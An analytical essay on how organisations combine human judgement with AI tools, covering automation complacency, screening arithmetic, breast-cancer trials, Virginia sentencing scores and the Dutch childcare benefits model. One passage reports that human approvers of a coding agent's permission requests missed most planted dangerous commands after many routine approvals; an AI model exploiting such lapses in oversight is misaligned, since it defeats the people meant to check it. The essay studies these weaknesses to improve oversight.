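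Nobody seems to have run both tests on staff using an AI tool at work, but several studies have changed a tool's accuracy. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. For some participants the system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, and for others it alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were substantially worse at noticing faults the system had missed. Constant reliability seems to have made them less attentive even when it was low, which is hard to explain as learned reliance. The changes in reliability kept the other group alert, much as unexpected events made practice open to change again in the organisations Tyre and Orlikowski studied.

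Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, tested an update that made an AI more accurate overall but introduced errors in cases where users had learned to trust it. The participants had to decide whether objects on an assembly line were defective. With this update, people and AI together could perform worse than before. The participants had correctly learned when to rely on the tool, but the update made that knowledge out of date. Learned reliance does respond to accuracy, but it can lag behind, and until it catches up it produces the same mistakes as habit.

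In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Because of a technical glitch, some of the scores shown to staff were wrong. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Neither habit nor general trust in the tool would explain this difference, because both would lead staff to treat right and wrong scores alike. The staff seem to have been checking individual cases, which they could do because they had other information about the family.

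The evidence for coding agents is suggestive at most. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. In a study with paid testers, the company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after answering 50 or more requests.

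The decline in testers' vigilance after dozens of harmless requests is consistent with habit. But a tester who had seen 50 safe requests also had some reason to expect the next one to be safe, and because each session contained only one dangerous command, she had no chance to learn otherwise. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests than careful ones. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no project of their own to lose.

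Anthropic published these results to promote an alternative to manual approval. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans start in a mode in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. This removes much of the repeated clicking that could become a habit. A software setting can also preserve a practice without any habit. If a user turned on full automatic approval months ago, it stays on until somebody changes it. The supplier can change the default for all new sessions in a day, faster than any manager could change users' habit of clicking to approve.

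### Routines that keep changing

The opposing view is that routines never really settle. Feldman (2000), in *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*, spent four years studying the student housing department of a large American university, including how it hired and trained staff and moved students in each year. She had expected stable routines but found that they kept changing. Staff looked at how each round had turned out and altered the next one to fix a problem, to do more after a good result showed them they could, or to get closer to an ideal.

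In *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change*, Feldman and Pentland (2003) explain how this is possible by distinguishing people's general idea of a routine from what they do on a particular occasion. At the clinic, the general idea might be that images flagged with a score above 60 go to the colleague next door. One Tuesday he is ill, so a radiologist sends the image to him at home and gets an answer faster than usual. If others copy her, the general idea of the routine changes too.

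Orlikowski later moved closer to this view. After her work with Tyre, she published a two-year study of customer support staff at a software company who were using a new shared system to track calls. The staff began by recording their work on each problem. Later they divided the calls between junior and senior specialists, and some began reading colleagues' open cases and offering help unasked. AcaWiki's *Improvising organizational transformation over time*, a summary of the study, notes that nobody had anticipated many of the changes that emerged at each point. Orlikowski thought the changes themselves were specific to that firm, but expected the same process of continual small adjustments elsewhere.

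*Adoption Strategies and Workarounds in the Evolution of Information Infrastructures*, a study of Scotland's shared patient summaries, found that the system kept evolving after it was well established, as different professions repaired it and worked around it. The National Academies' *People and Technology in the Workplace* (1991) treats unchanging routines as more likely a sign of failure than of success, because work tends to keep changing when people use flexible tools successfully. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that adopting generative AI is a continuous process, because users of such adaptable software are always partly designing it.

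The two sides may be counting different things. A department can adjust its practice every week and still never reconsider whether to look at the flags the tool puts on bedside X-rays. Someone counting small adjustments would find constant change there, even though that problem remained unsolved. For decision rules, whether a specific problem gets solved matters more than how often practice changes, because staff have to change how they treat a recommendation they disagree with.

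Feldman's housing staff could also tell by evening whether a moving-in day had gone badly. The clinic's radiologists may never hear about a tumour they dismissed, so they have much less reason to repair their practice. A practice might therefore become fixed unless people see its results quickly.

The cases described so far give this idea some support. In the study by Mayer and colleagues, the seed sorters got quick feedback and changed their practice, while the loan consultants got little and largely kept theirs. The Dutch intelligence officers kept revising their role for two and a half years, though they may not have learned whether their changes improved policing. But the breast radiologists were still dismissing a tool's marks years after the hospital bought it, and judges in Kentucky drifted back towards their earlier practice after a law required them to consult a risk score. The judges'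 case also suggests that the practice people had before a tool arrived can be harder to change than anything they improvise afterwards.

These sources provide little long-term evidence. Mayer and colleagues followed their cases for about six years, but they relied on interviews and visits, so they could not measure how often staff accepted correct or incorrect outputs. Lebovitz and colleagues observed the radiologists for only ten months. Anthropic's chart covers about five months.

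Research on ordinary workplace software often stops early too. *Adaptation to Information Technology* (2016) surveyed employees four times over six months in each of two organisations introducing new systems. Kahrau, in *Repairing Routines*, studied a large German bank before and just after it replaced a system it had used for more than thirty years, and again six months later. According to Tyre and Orlikowski, six months is long enough for a practice to settle, but a researcher who leaves then cannot find out whether it lasts.

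A hospital could fill part of this gap from its own records. It would need each radiologist's first reading, the tool's flag and the final report from the first several years of use, along with the date of every software update. It would also need independent readers to review a sample of the X-rays from each year.

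## How the rule changes the accuracy of decisions

The same radiologist and the same tool give very different results depending on how the clinic combines their answers. The radiologists would need some luck for their improvised habit to be the best way of using the tool, but if it were, a written decision rule would not make their diagnoses more accurate.

### One reader and one tool under different rules

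Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a reader or tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader or tool does not flag. The clinic needs both figures, because a tool that flags every X-ray has a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a specificity of zero. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute when a disease is rare, because if one patient in a hundred has a tumour, a tool that never flags anything is right 99 per cent of the time.

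In this example, 100 of 10,000 X-rays show a tumour. The radiologist has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, so on her own she finds 80 tumours and raises 495 false alarms among the 9,900 healthy patients. The tool's sensitivity is 85 per cent and its specificity is 90 per cent. We assume for now that their errors are independent, so the tool is no more likely to miss a tumour because she has missed it.

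The clinic could order a CT scan if either of them flags the X-ray. A tumour then escapes only if both miss it, which happens in 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 per cent, of cases. A healthy patient avoids the scan only if both clear him, which happens in 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent. Alternatively, the clinic could order a scan only if both flag the X-ray. They both see 0.80 × 0.85, or 68 per cent, of the tumours, and both wrongly flag 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent, of the healthy patients. Writing Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity, R for the reader and T for the tool, the general formulas are:

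- Act if either flags: sensitivity = 1 − (1 − Se_R)(1 − Se_T); specificity = Sp_R × Sp_T
- Act if both flag: sensitivity = Se_R × Se_T; specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp_R)(1 − Sp_T)

The clinic could also escalate disagreements to a third person. The reader and the tool disagree on 1,415 X-rays, of which 29 show a tumour and 1,386 do not. A third person who is as accurate as the reader would recognise about 23 of the 29 tumours and wrongly flag about 69 of the healthy patients. The clinic would add these to the cases that the reader and the tool both flagged.

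| Rule | Tumours found (of 100) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | 80 | 495 |
| Tool alone | 85 | 990 |
| Act if either flags | 97 | about 1,436 |
| Act if both flag | 68 | about 50 |
| Third person settles disagreements | about 91 | about 119 |

Compared with the reader alone, acting on either flag finds 17 more tumours but raises 941 more false alarms, about 55 for each extra tumour. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a CT scan and the harm a missed tumour does to the patient. Requiring both flags would make more sense if the next step were surgery. Escalation is easier to recommend because it finds more tumours than the reader alone and raises fewer false alarms. It requires 1,415 extra readings, about 14 per cent more than the 10,000 the clinic already does.

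Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied this escalation rule and showed that the tool's cut-off, the score above which it raises a flag, helps determine how many people must flag a case for it to count as positive. If the cut-off is so low that the tool flags everything, one of the two people is enough. If it is so high that the tool flags nothing, both must flag the case. So a supplier that moves the cut-off in an update changes the clinic's rule, even if the written procedure stays the same. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes using experts' evaluations of a sample of AI answers to decide which answers to release and which to pass to a person, so that the error rate among released answers stays below a chosen level.

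### What habit does to the result

"A human makes the final decision" describes more than one row of the table. A radiologist who orders a scan whenever she or the tool flags a patient finds 97 tumours. One who hides the tool's boxes finds 80. One who trusts the tool to clear patients, and so orders scans only for those they both flag, finds 68.

Leaving the decision to her could at best find as many tumours as acting on either flag, with far fewer false alarms. The tool flags 17 of the tumours she missed and about 940 healthy patients whom she correctly judged normal. If she looked again at these X-rays, recognised every tumour and rejected every false flag, she would find 97 tumours in total and still raise only 495 false alarms.

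But she may re-examine only some of the tool's extra flags. If she re-examines a share q of them, and recognises every tumour when she does, she finds 80 + 17q. With q at 0.2 that is about 83, so the tool helps her find about three more tumours out of a possible 17. Even this estimate is generous, since she overlooked all 17 the first time. If she recognised only half of them on a second look, she would find fewer than 82.

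A radiologist can easily end up with a low q, because only about one in 56 of the extra flags marks a tumour and she can dismiss dozens in a row without making a mistake. In the three departments that Lebovitz and colleagues observed, the lung radiologists' q would have been close to 1 and the breast radiologists' much lower.

Such practices can vary widely within one hospital system. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced a tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, some radiologists rejected half of the tool's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. Some of this variation may come from differences between patients. Overall, the share rejected fell from 30 per cent at the start to 12 per cent by the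 second year. Like any acceptance rate, this does not show how carefully the radiologists looked, so it does not measure q. Mortality did not change, but it is too blunt a measure to show whether the radiologists who rejected half the findings were missing clots.

### When errors overlap

Assuming that the reader and the tool make independent errors overstates how much the tool helps, because some tumours, such as one hidden behind the heart, are hard for both to see. Suppose the tool still finds 85 tumours in all, but only 8 of the 20 that the reader missed. Acting on either flag then finds 88 tumours instead of 97, and the formula for habit becomes 80 + 8q. Requiring both flags finds 77 instead of 68. Overlapping false alarms also narrow the gap between the two rules, so the choice between them matters less the more the reader's and the tool's errors overlap.

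Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine the example of a tool that finds 95 per cent of lung nodules when radiologists find 90 per cent. He expects radiologists to catch some of the 5 per cent that the tool misses. They would catch nine-tenths of those nodules if their errors were independent of the tool's, and none if the tool missed only nodules that radiologists also miss.

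People may also rely less on a tool whose strengths overlap with their own. In the experiments reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), participants ignored the AI more on a task where its strengths added little to theirs. The paper suggests that they learned to rely on it less because they had seldom seen it be right when they were wrong.

Another weakness of escalation is that the 29 disputed tumours are probably harder than average to recognise, because each has already been missed once. If the third person recognised only half of them, the clinic would find 82 or 83 tumours, barely more than the reader alone. If the third person also wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the disputed healthy patients instead of 5 per cent, there would be about 257 false alarms, still roughly half as many as the reader raises. The rule would then lose most of its advantage in sensitivity but little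 of its advantage in specificity.

A German screening study provides real figures to compare with the invented ones. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists and an AI tool separately read the mammograms of 15,356 women, and a conference then reviewed every case that any of them had flagged. Of the 115 cancers found, the average reader had flagged 76.5 per cent and the tool 88.7 per cent. If their errors were independent, at least one of the two would have flagged 97.3 per cent of the cancers, and the measured figure was 96.5 per cent. For two human readers, the expected figure was 94.5 per cent and the measured figure was 91.3 per cent.

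The 115 cancers exclude any that both radiologists and the tool missed. Leaving out such cases makes errors look more independent than they are, so the close match for the reader and the tool is weaker evidence than it appears. The comparison still suggests that two radiologists' errors overlap more than either radiologist's errors overlap with the tool's. Berger and Analytis's team found the same pattern in five of the six sets of decisions they examined. A tool can therefore be a useful second opinion even if it is no better than a second radiologist.

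### Studies that compare use with non-use

Much of the field evidence compares people who have a tool with people who don't. Such a study can show whether the tool helps under whatever practice the staff followed, but not whether the same staff would have done better under another rule, which is the evidence needed to test the claim about decision rules.

The longest record of this kind concerns computer-aided detection, older software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read the same 120 cases with and without the software, which placed an average of 2.8 marks per case. When cancer was present, they identified it in 42.1 per cent of readings with the software, up from 32.2 per cent without it. But they also wanted to recall healthy women in 23.9 per cent of readings, up from 16.9 per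 cent. All 19 recalled more women with the software. This is roughly what the arithmetic predicts if readers move towards recalling a woman whenever either they or the software flag something.

Results from ordinary practice in the United States were more disappointing. Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported in 2007 that mammography centres that adopted the software recalled and biopsied more women, with no clear gain in cancers detected. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared mammograms that radiologists had read with and without the software, and found no improvement in accuracy. Neither study gave radiologists a rule for handling the software's marks. The extra recalls in the 2007 study could have come from radiologists accepting too many marks, and the lack of improvement in the 2015 study from radiologists ignoring nearly all of them, but poor software would explain both results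 just as well.

*Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, comes closer to the question because it looks at how often managers overrode a recommendation. It examines companies that had introduced a test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs. New employees stayed longer after the test came in. Managers could still hire a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one, but those who made more of these exceptions ended up with employees who left sooner. If the managers had made exceptions because they knew something the test did not, their employees should have stayed at least as long.

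This is evidence against unlimited discretion, but no managers had been assigned a stricter rule for comparison. Managers who often overrode the test may have been filling less attractive jobs, which people leave sooner regardless of who is hired. A manager could also reasonably prefer someone who will be excellent for a year to someone who will be adequate for three.

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz (2023) in which 227 radiologists assessed 324 past chest X-rays, with or without an AI prediction and with or without the patient's clinical history. In the main design, 159 of them each read 60 cases, 15 under each of the four conditions. On average, the AI predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate, although the tool on its own was more accurate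 than most of them. The predictions improved accuracy when they were confident and reduced it when they were uncertain. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, and treated the two as independent when they were not.

The experiment varied the information radiologists received, but they always made the decision. The researchers used their answers to calculate what other rules would have achieved, and concluded that the clinic should usually send a case either to the radiologist or to the AI, and seldom to a radiologist with AI help. No radiologist in the experiment worked under such a rule. Rajpurkar repeated the advice in Orenstein (2025), *Getting Along With AI*, where he argued for sorting cases by type and giving each type to whichever handles it better. He co-founded a company that develops AI for radiology, so he has a commercial interest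 in tools that read some scans alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the broadest summary of laboratory work, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In over 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then decided, so these averages mostly describe one vague rule. Only three experiments fixed in advance which parts of the task the person and the AI would do. Their combined result was slightly positive, but so uncertain that the true effect could easily be negative.

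In the same data, discretion worked where people were better than the AI. There, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people classifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. The participants must often have overridden the AI when it was wrong and followed it when they were wrong themselves. With fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached only 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a clinic that wants to leave the choice to its radiologists would have to know how they compare with the tool.

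These averages may underestimate how well staff could decide after learning on the job. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions where participants learned the correct answers. Results tended to be better in those conditions, especially when the AI also explained its output. None of the papers varied the feedback itself, so the difference could have other causes.

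More recent work also often examines only one arrangement. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies, in all of which clinicians judged first, then saw the AI output and made the final decision. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* compares examinations read with an AI tool to those read without it at 12 German screening sites.

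### Studies that vary the rule

Breast screening provides the best direct comparisons, because in many countries two people already read each mammogram and the screening services have a procedure for disagreements. Researchers can replace one reader with an AI tool and calculate the result under several rules.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, combined a Google tool's decisions with those of the original first reader for 45,602 women from two NHS centres. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated the cases that each centre's procedure would have sent for arbitration. If a flag from either the first reader or the tool had been enough to recall a woman, sensitivity would have been 65.4 per cent and specificity 88.2 per cent. After arbitration, the figures were 49.2 and 96.8 per cent. Both sensitivities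 look low because the researchers also counted cancers that came to light in the three years or so after the screening.

For the same women, with the same first reader and tool, arbitration removed about 3,900 false alarms and lost about 117 cancers. It also removed most of the gain in sensitivity from using the tool. The reader and the tool together had a sensitivity almost ten points higher than two human readers before arbitration, but only 1.2 points higher afterwards.

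The arbiters' overrides were mostly right, since they removed far more false alarms than they dismissed cancers. But in 93 of the cases where they overruled the tool, the woman had cancer or developed it later. Experts had marked the cancer's location in 84 of these cases, and in 36 of those the tool had marked the wrong place. An arbiter who saw nothing suspicious at the marked spot had read it correctly. In another 24, the tool had marked only the cancer. These cases support the suspicion that disputed cases are harder than average, and they show that a third person's general accuracy is a poor predictor of her accuracy on disputed cases.

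Google supplied the tool and several of the researchers, but the tool's quality affects the comparison between the two rules less than it affects the comparison with human readers. The arbiters also knew that their decisions would not affect any patient, and they might well be more cautious about dismissing a flag if a woman were waiting for the result.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) tested one tool in Aberdeen under 17 rules specified in advance, with 10,889 women. Under the one rule that ran live, human reviewers examined a case if the tool had flagged it but the usual reading by two people had not led to a recall. They reviewed 1,345 such cases and recalled 55 women, which increased recalls by 11.3 per cent. They found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found.

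Under a different rule, meant to save work, no second person read a woman's mammogram if the same tool and the first reader agreed that she did not need to be recalled. At one cut-off, this would have reduced the workload by 37 per cent and recalls by 12.2 per cent, and still found every cancer that routine screening found. Combining the two rules would have found 10.4 per cent more cancers with up to 31 per cent less work and almost the same number of recalls.

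Doctors examined the women and confirmed the 11 extra cancers, so that evidence is solid. The savings come from a simulation, which de Vries and colleagues acknowledge depends on readers behaving the same way under the new rule. A first reader who knows that nobody will check her "normal" unless the tool flags the case might read more carefully, or she might start leaving difficult cases to the tool. The reviewers also dismissed 1,290 of the tool's flags, and it will take three years of follow-up to find out how many of those women had cancer.

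*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies covering about a million screenings. Some of the studies compare different rules on the same women. In a Swedish study of 55,581 women, two radiologists found 4.50 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 2.93 per cent of them. One radiologist with an AI tool found 4.70 per 1,000 and recalled 2.80 per cent. Two radiologists with the tool found 4.84 per 1,000 and recalled 3.1 per cent. Under all three rules, a consensus meeting settled disagreements.

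Acting on either flag without such a meeting did much worse in a German simulation. Recalls rose from 13.4 to as much as 25.5 per cent, with no gain in cancers found. The calculation was somewhat biased against that rule, because when only the tool flagged a woman in the old records, nobody had examined her to check whether the tool was right.

In a Turkish simulation, acting on either flag found 4.56 cancers per 1,000, while having a second radiologist re-read flagged cases found 5.48. A re-read by itself should only be able to remove cases, but the second rule found more because it used a lower cut-off for the tool, which sent more women to the radiologist. The researchers had also chosen a cut-off using the same data on which they tested it, which tends to make results look better than they would be on new patients.

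Outside breast screening, Berger and Analytis's team applied the escalation rule to existing decisions about skin cancer, deepfake videos, reoffending and world events. The rule was more accurate than a majority vote of three people in all six datasets, by between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points, and it needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human decisions. But the AI tool alone was even more accurate in every dataset. On accuracy alone, an organisation with such a tool would do best to let it decide. The reason to use the escalation rule instead is that the organisation wants a person to approve each decision, or fears that the tool will fail on cases unlike those in the test.

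One of the six datasets used forecasts from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The other five, like the mammography studies, used models built for a single task. The formulas apply to any tool, but researchers would need new measurements of how much a person's errors overlap with those of the newest general-purpose models.

Nearly all of these comparisons recombine decisions people made separately. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, instead changed the conditions under which people decided. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after seeing a first reader's marks. The study randomised whether those marks came from a person or an AI tool, and whether the radiologist knew which.

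Over 1,760 readings, the radiologists corrected 213 wrong first readings and changed 68 correct ones to wrong ones, including 13 in which they dismissed a cancer. They were about twice as likely to correct an error by the AI as one by a person. When they knew who or what had read first, they corrected errors in 19.1 per cent of cases, against 13.6 per cent when they did not. A clinic's rule could easily require that readers be told where a recommendation came from. Final decisions were still less accurate when the AI read first (80.8 per cent) than when a person did (85.0 per cent), because this tool raised more false alarms than the human readers and the radiologists did not catch them all.

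## Effects on consistency, accountability and learning

Two clerks at the tax office each get 90 out of 100 penalty decisions right. One wrongly fines ten people who filed late because they were ill, while the other lets off ten people who invented an illness. The office's accuracy is 90 per cent, and it would be the same if both clerks made the same kind of mistake. But whether a taxpayer who really was ill is fined depends on which clerk opens the file.

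The office also can't learn from accuracy figures whether it could justify a particular fine to the person who has to pay it, or whether its clerks are getting better at knowing when to overrule the tool.

### How like cases get different treatment

If an office has never decided how far an illness should count against the AI tool's recommendation, each clerk has to decide alone, and two clerks may treat similar cases differently without breaking any rule. The difference can last for years because each clerk sees only their own files, which look consistent.

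Some of these differences have causes other than the tools. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judges' decisions, describes research in which judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk of crime almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the range of risk, rather than concentrating on the riskiest. A recommendation that every judge sees could therefore make decisions more consistent, provided that judges use it in roughly the same way.

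### Risk scores in Virginia

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free up prison beds for them, it set a goal of keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. The state's Sentencing Commission built a points checklist to choose which nonviolent offenders to divert, and introduced it statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. The checklist predicts whether someone will be convicted of another felony within three years. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more earlier spells in adult jail or prison add only nine.

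If a defendant scores below a cutoff, the judge's cover sheet has a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". This means diversion to probation or, in more serious cases, a shorter jail sentence. The checklist is far simpler than most current AI tools, but the judge has the same kind of choice as the radiologist with her flag.

Virginia did have some rules for this choice. Its sentencing guidelines are voluntary, but a judge who goes outside the recommended range must give written reasons. A tick widened the range to include diversion and left the ordinary jail sentence inside it. A judge could therefore ignore a tick without explanation, but had to explain diverting someone who had none. (IPIC also demands reasons for only one of the two answers, though there it is the refusal that needs them.)

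Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, used the commission's records to find out what judges did with the scores. They compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, who were much alike apart from the tick. To measure the overall effect, they compared sentences before and after July 2002, using offenders the checklist didn't cover to account for other changes over the same years.

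A recommendation for diversion led to lighter sentences. Defendants who barely qualified for one were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. But judges followed only 44 per cent of these recommendations, and they diverted 16 per cent of the defendants who had none. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, often with a sentence the prosecutor has already negotiated, so prosecutors effectively made some of these choices.

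### Differences between judges and between defendants

In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, half the judges said they always or almost always considered the score, and 38 per cent said they relied mainly on their own experience. One judge told other researchers, "I also don't go to psychics." Prison Policy Initiative (2018), a research and advocacy group, reports a survey in which 29 per cent of Virginia judges were very familiar with the tool and 22 per cent were slightly or not at all familiar with it.

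The tool's recommendation to divert a defendant therefore carried more weight in some courtrooms than in others. This was partly due to judges' attitudes, but judges were also more likely to divert people in counties that had somewhere to send them, such as a mental health programme. The Equal Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, adds that some judges said nobody had trained them to use the tool. A decision rule would not have provided programmes or training.

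Judges also used the scores differently for different defendants. In the *Online Appendix* to a later version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) compare defendants with the same risk score and recommended sentence, and adjust for differences between judges. Defendants under 23 got sentences about 23 per cent shorter than older defendants, and Black defendants got sentences about 12 per cent longer than others.

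These two gaps need different responses. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because immature people are less to blame, and judges who did so here were probably pursuing a different goal from the checklist's rather than misjudging risk. A gap by race has no such defence, though the checklist doesn't seem to have created it, since Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial disparities changed across the state. But in the courts where the tick appeared to matter most, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17 per cent relative to white defendants' after the checklist came in. The researchers call this a red flag but hesitate to generalise from it, because judges who respond more to the checklist may differ from their colleagues in other ways. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) mentions a related pattern in Kentucky, where judges ignored lenient recommendations more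 often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

Overall, the checklist changed neither the share of nonviolent offenders who were incarcerated nor the average length of their sentences, but sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high ones. The state had meant a tick to make some sentences lighter and an empty box to change nothing, but judges evidently took an empty box as a reason to be tougher. This is the study's clearest sign that judges were following an unstated rule. A line on the cover sheet could have told them what an empty box meant, though they might still have ignored it.

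Reoffending didn't fall either, and in the main comparison the share of offenders with a new felony conviction within three years rose by about one percentage point. Judges also seem to have lost interest. They diverted 45 to 50 per cent of low-scoring defendants in the early years, but 35 to 40 per cent by the later years of the data, which run to 2017.

A strict rule would have made sentences more uniform. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulate what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Fewer people would have gone to jail or prison, but young people would have got longer sentences. In the 2019 version, young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with the actual rise of 4 points after the checklist was introduced. *Man and machine*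 adds that reoffending would have been slightly higher. Virginia could have written a rule that kept the leniency towards young defendants, for example by telling judges how to weigh youth against a high score, but nobody has tested such a rule.

The missing rule contributed to inconsistency in Virginia but was not the main cause. Judges disagreed about what sentences are for, and would have done so without any checklist. The gap was also partly deliberate. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes how the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin approved risk scores in sentencing because judges keep discretion over how to use them. Indiana's court trusted trial judges to give the scores "appropriate weight". Nobody can check whether a judge has done that unless she records the weight she gave them.

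### Showing that someone considered the case

The taxpayer who was ill appeals against his fine. The office replies that a clerk made the decision, and gives her name. To show that she considered his case, the office would need to know what she looked at and what she concluded from it. She handled 60 cases that day and can't remember, so without a record the office can't find out. Without a rule, it also can't judge whether she should have asked him for a doctor's note before accepting the tool's recommendation.

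When a clerk accepts an AI recommendation and the record shows only her name and the date, nobody can tell from it whether she considered the recommendation carefully or clicked without reading. The office therefore can't identify careless clerks, and a careful clerk has no evidence to defend herself with if her decision is questioned.

Naming one person as the decision-maker can also draw attention away from the person who actually made the choice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises fieldwork by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin in a large police department and a criminal court, where algorithmic tools tended to move discretion to less visible and less accountable parts of the organisation. The Dutch intelligence officers who discarded predictions before police managers saw them are an example. A manager who signed the patrol plan could not have accounted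 for choices he didn't know about.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96 per cent for those on low incomes, and later works out what each family was entitled to. In 2013 the tax authorities, which run the scheme, adopted a risk classification model that scored applications on how likely they were to be inaccurate, and officials reviewed those with high scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), these officials could not see the information behind a score. A family's payments were suspended when the model selected its application, before an official opened the file.

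An official in this position can't check the flag, because she doesn't know what it is about. She can only search the application for problems, and a long application often contains one. If she finds none, she can't tell whether the model was mistaken or she missed something. Since the default is suspension, the family goes another week without money if she leaves the file for another week.

She also can't tell a parent why the model chose them. Amnesty International reports that the authorities asked parents for more evidence but often didn't answer when parents asked what was missing. The model's hidden workings explain only some of this silence, because an official who had found an unsigned contract could have told the parent. The authorities consistently refused to explain even their own decisions.

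One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and applicants who didn't got higher scores. Amnesty International calls this racial profiling. A reviewer who can't see the model's inputs can hardly object to the use of nationality.

Official bodies also found discrimination. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for handling data on applicants' dual nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way, according to a press article in the AI Incident Database. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to be selected for checks or enforcement, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

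The model was a small part of a much larger scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Amnesty International does not attribute all the harm to the discrimination it describes. Much of the harm came from clear rules written by people. If a parent had forgotten a signature or paid their own share of the costs late, the authorities could reclaim all the benefits they had paid and stop any future ones. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, they assumed without checking that the parent had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. The authorities also had to seize enough money to cover the cost of their new methods of detecting fraud.

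A good rule for reviewing scores would have required officials to see the reasons for a flag and specified what was enough to clear an application. That might have spared some families the suspension. But it would have left the €3,000 threshold in place, so a gap in the rules for using the model at most contributed to the harm. The authorities applied the threshold to everyone alike, which also shows why consistency should not be treated as a goal in itself.

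### Who gets the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. Elish argues that people may wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had little control over what the system did. Her term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, the moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

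The lack of a decision rule makes it easier for a clinic to hold its radiologist responsible for a mistake. If she dismisses an AI flag and the patient turns out to have a tumour, the clinic can point to its policy that a human makes the final decision, and she has no rule to show that she followed. If there had been a rule, such as a second reading for scores above 50, an inquiry would have to ask whether the clinic had chosen a sensible threshold and employed enough people to do the second readings.

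Blame doesn't always fall on the person most directly involved, however. The whole Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 over tens of thousands of false accusations of childcare benefit fraud. An accident often involves a single operator, but one official's mistake could not explain so many false accusations.

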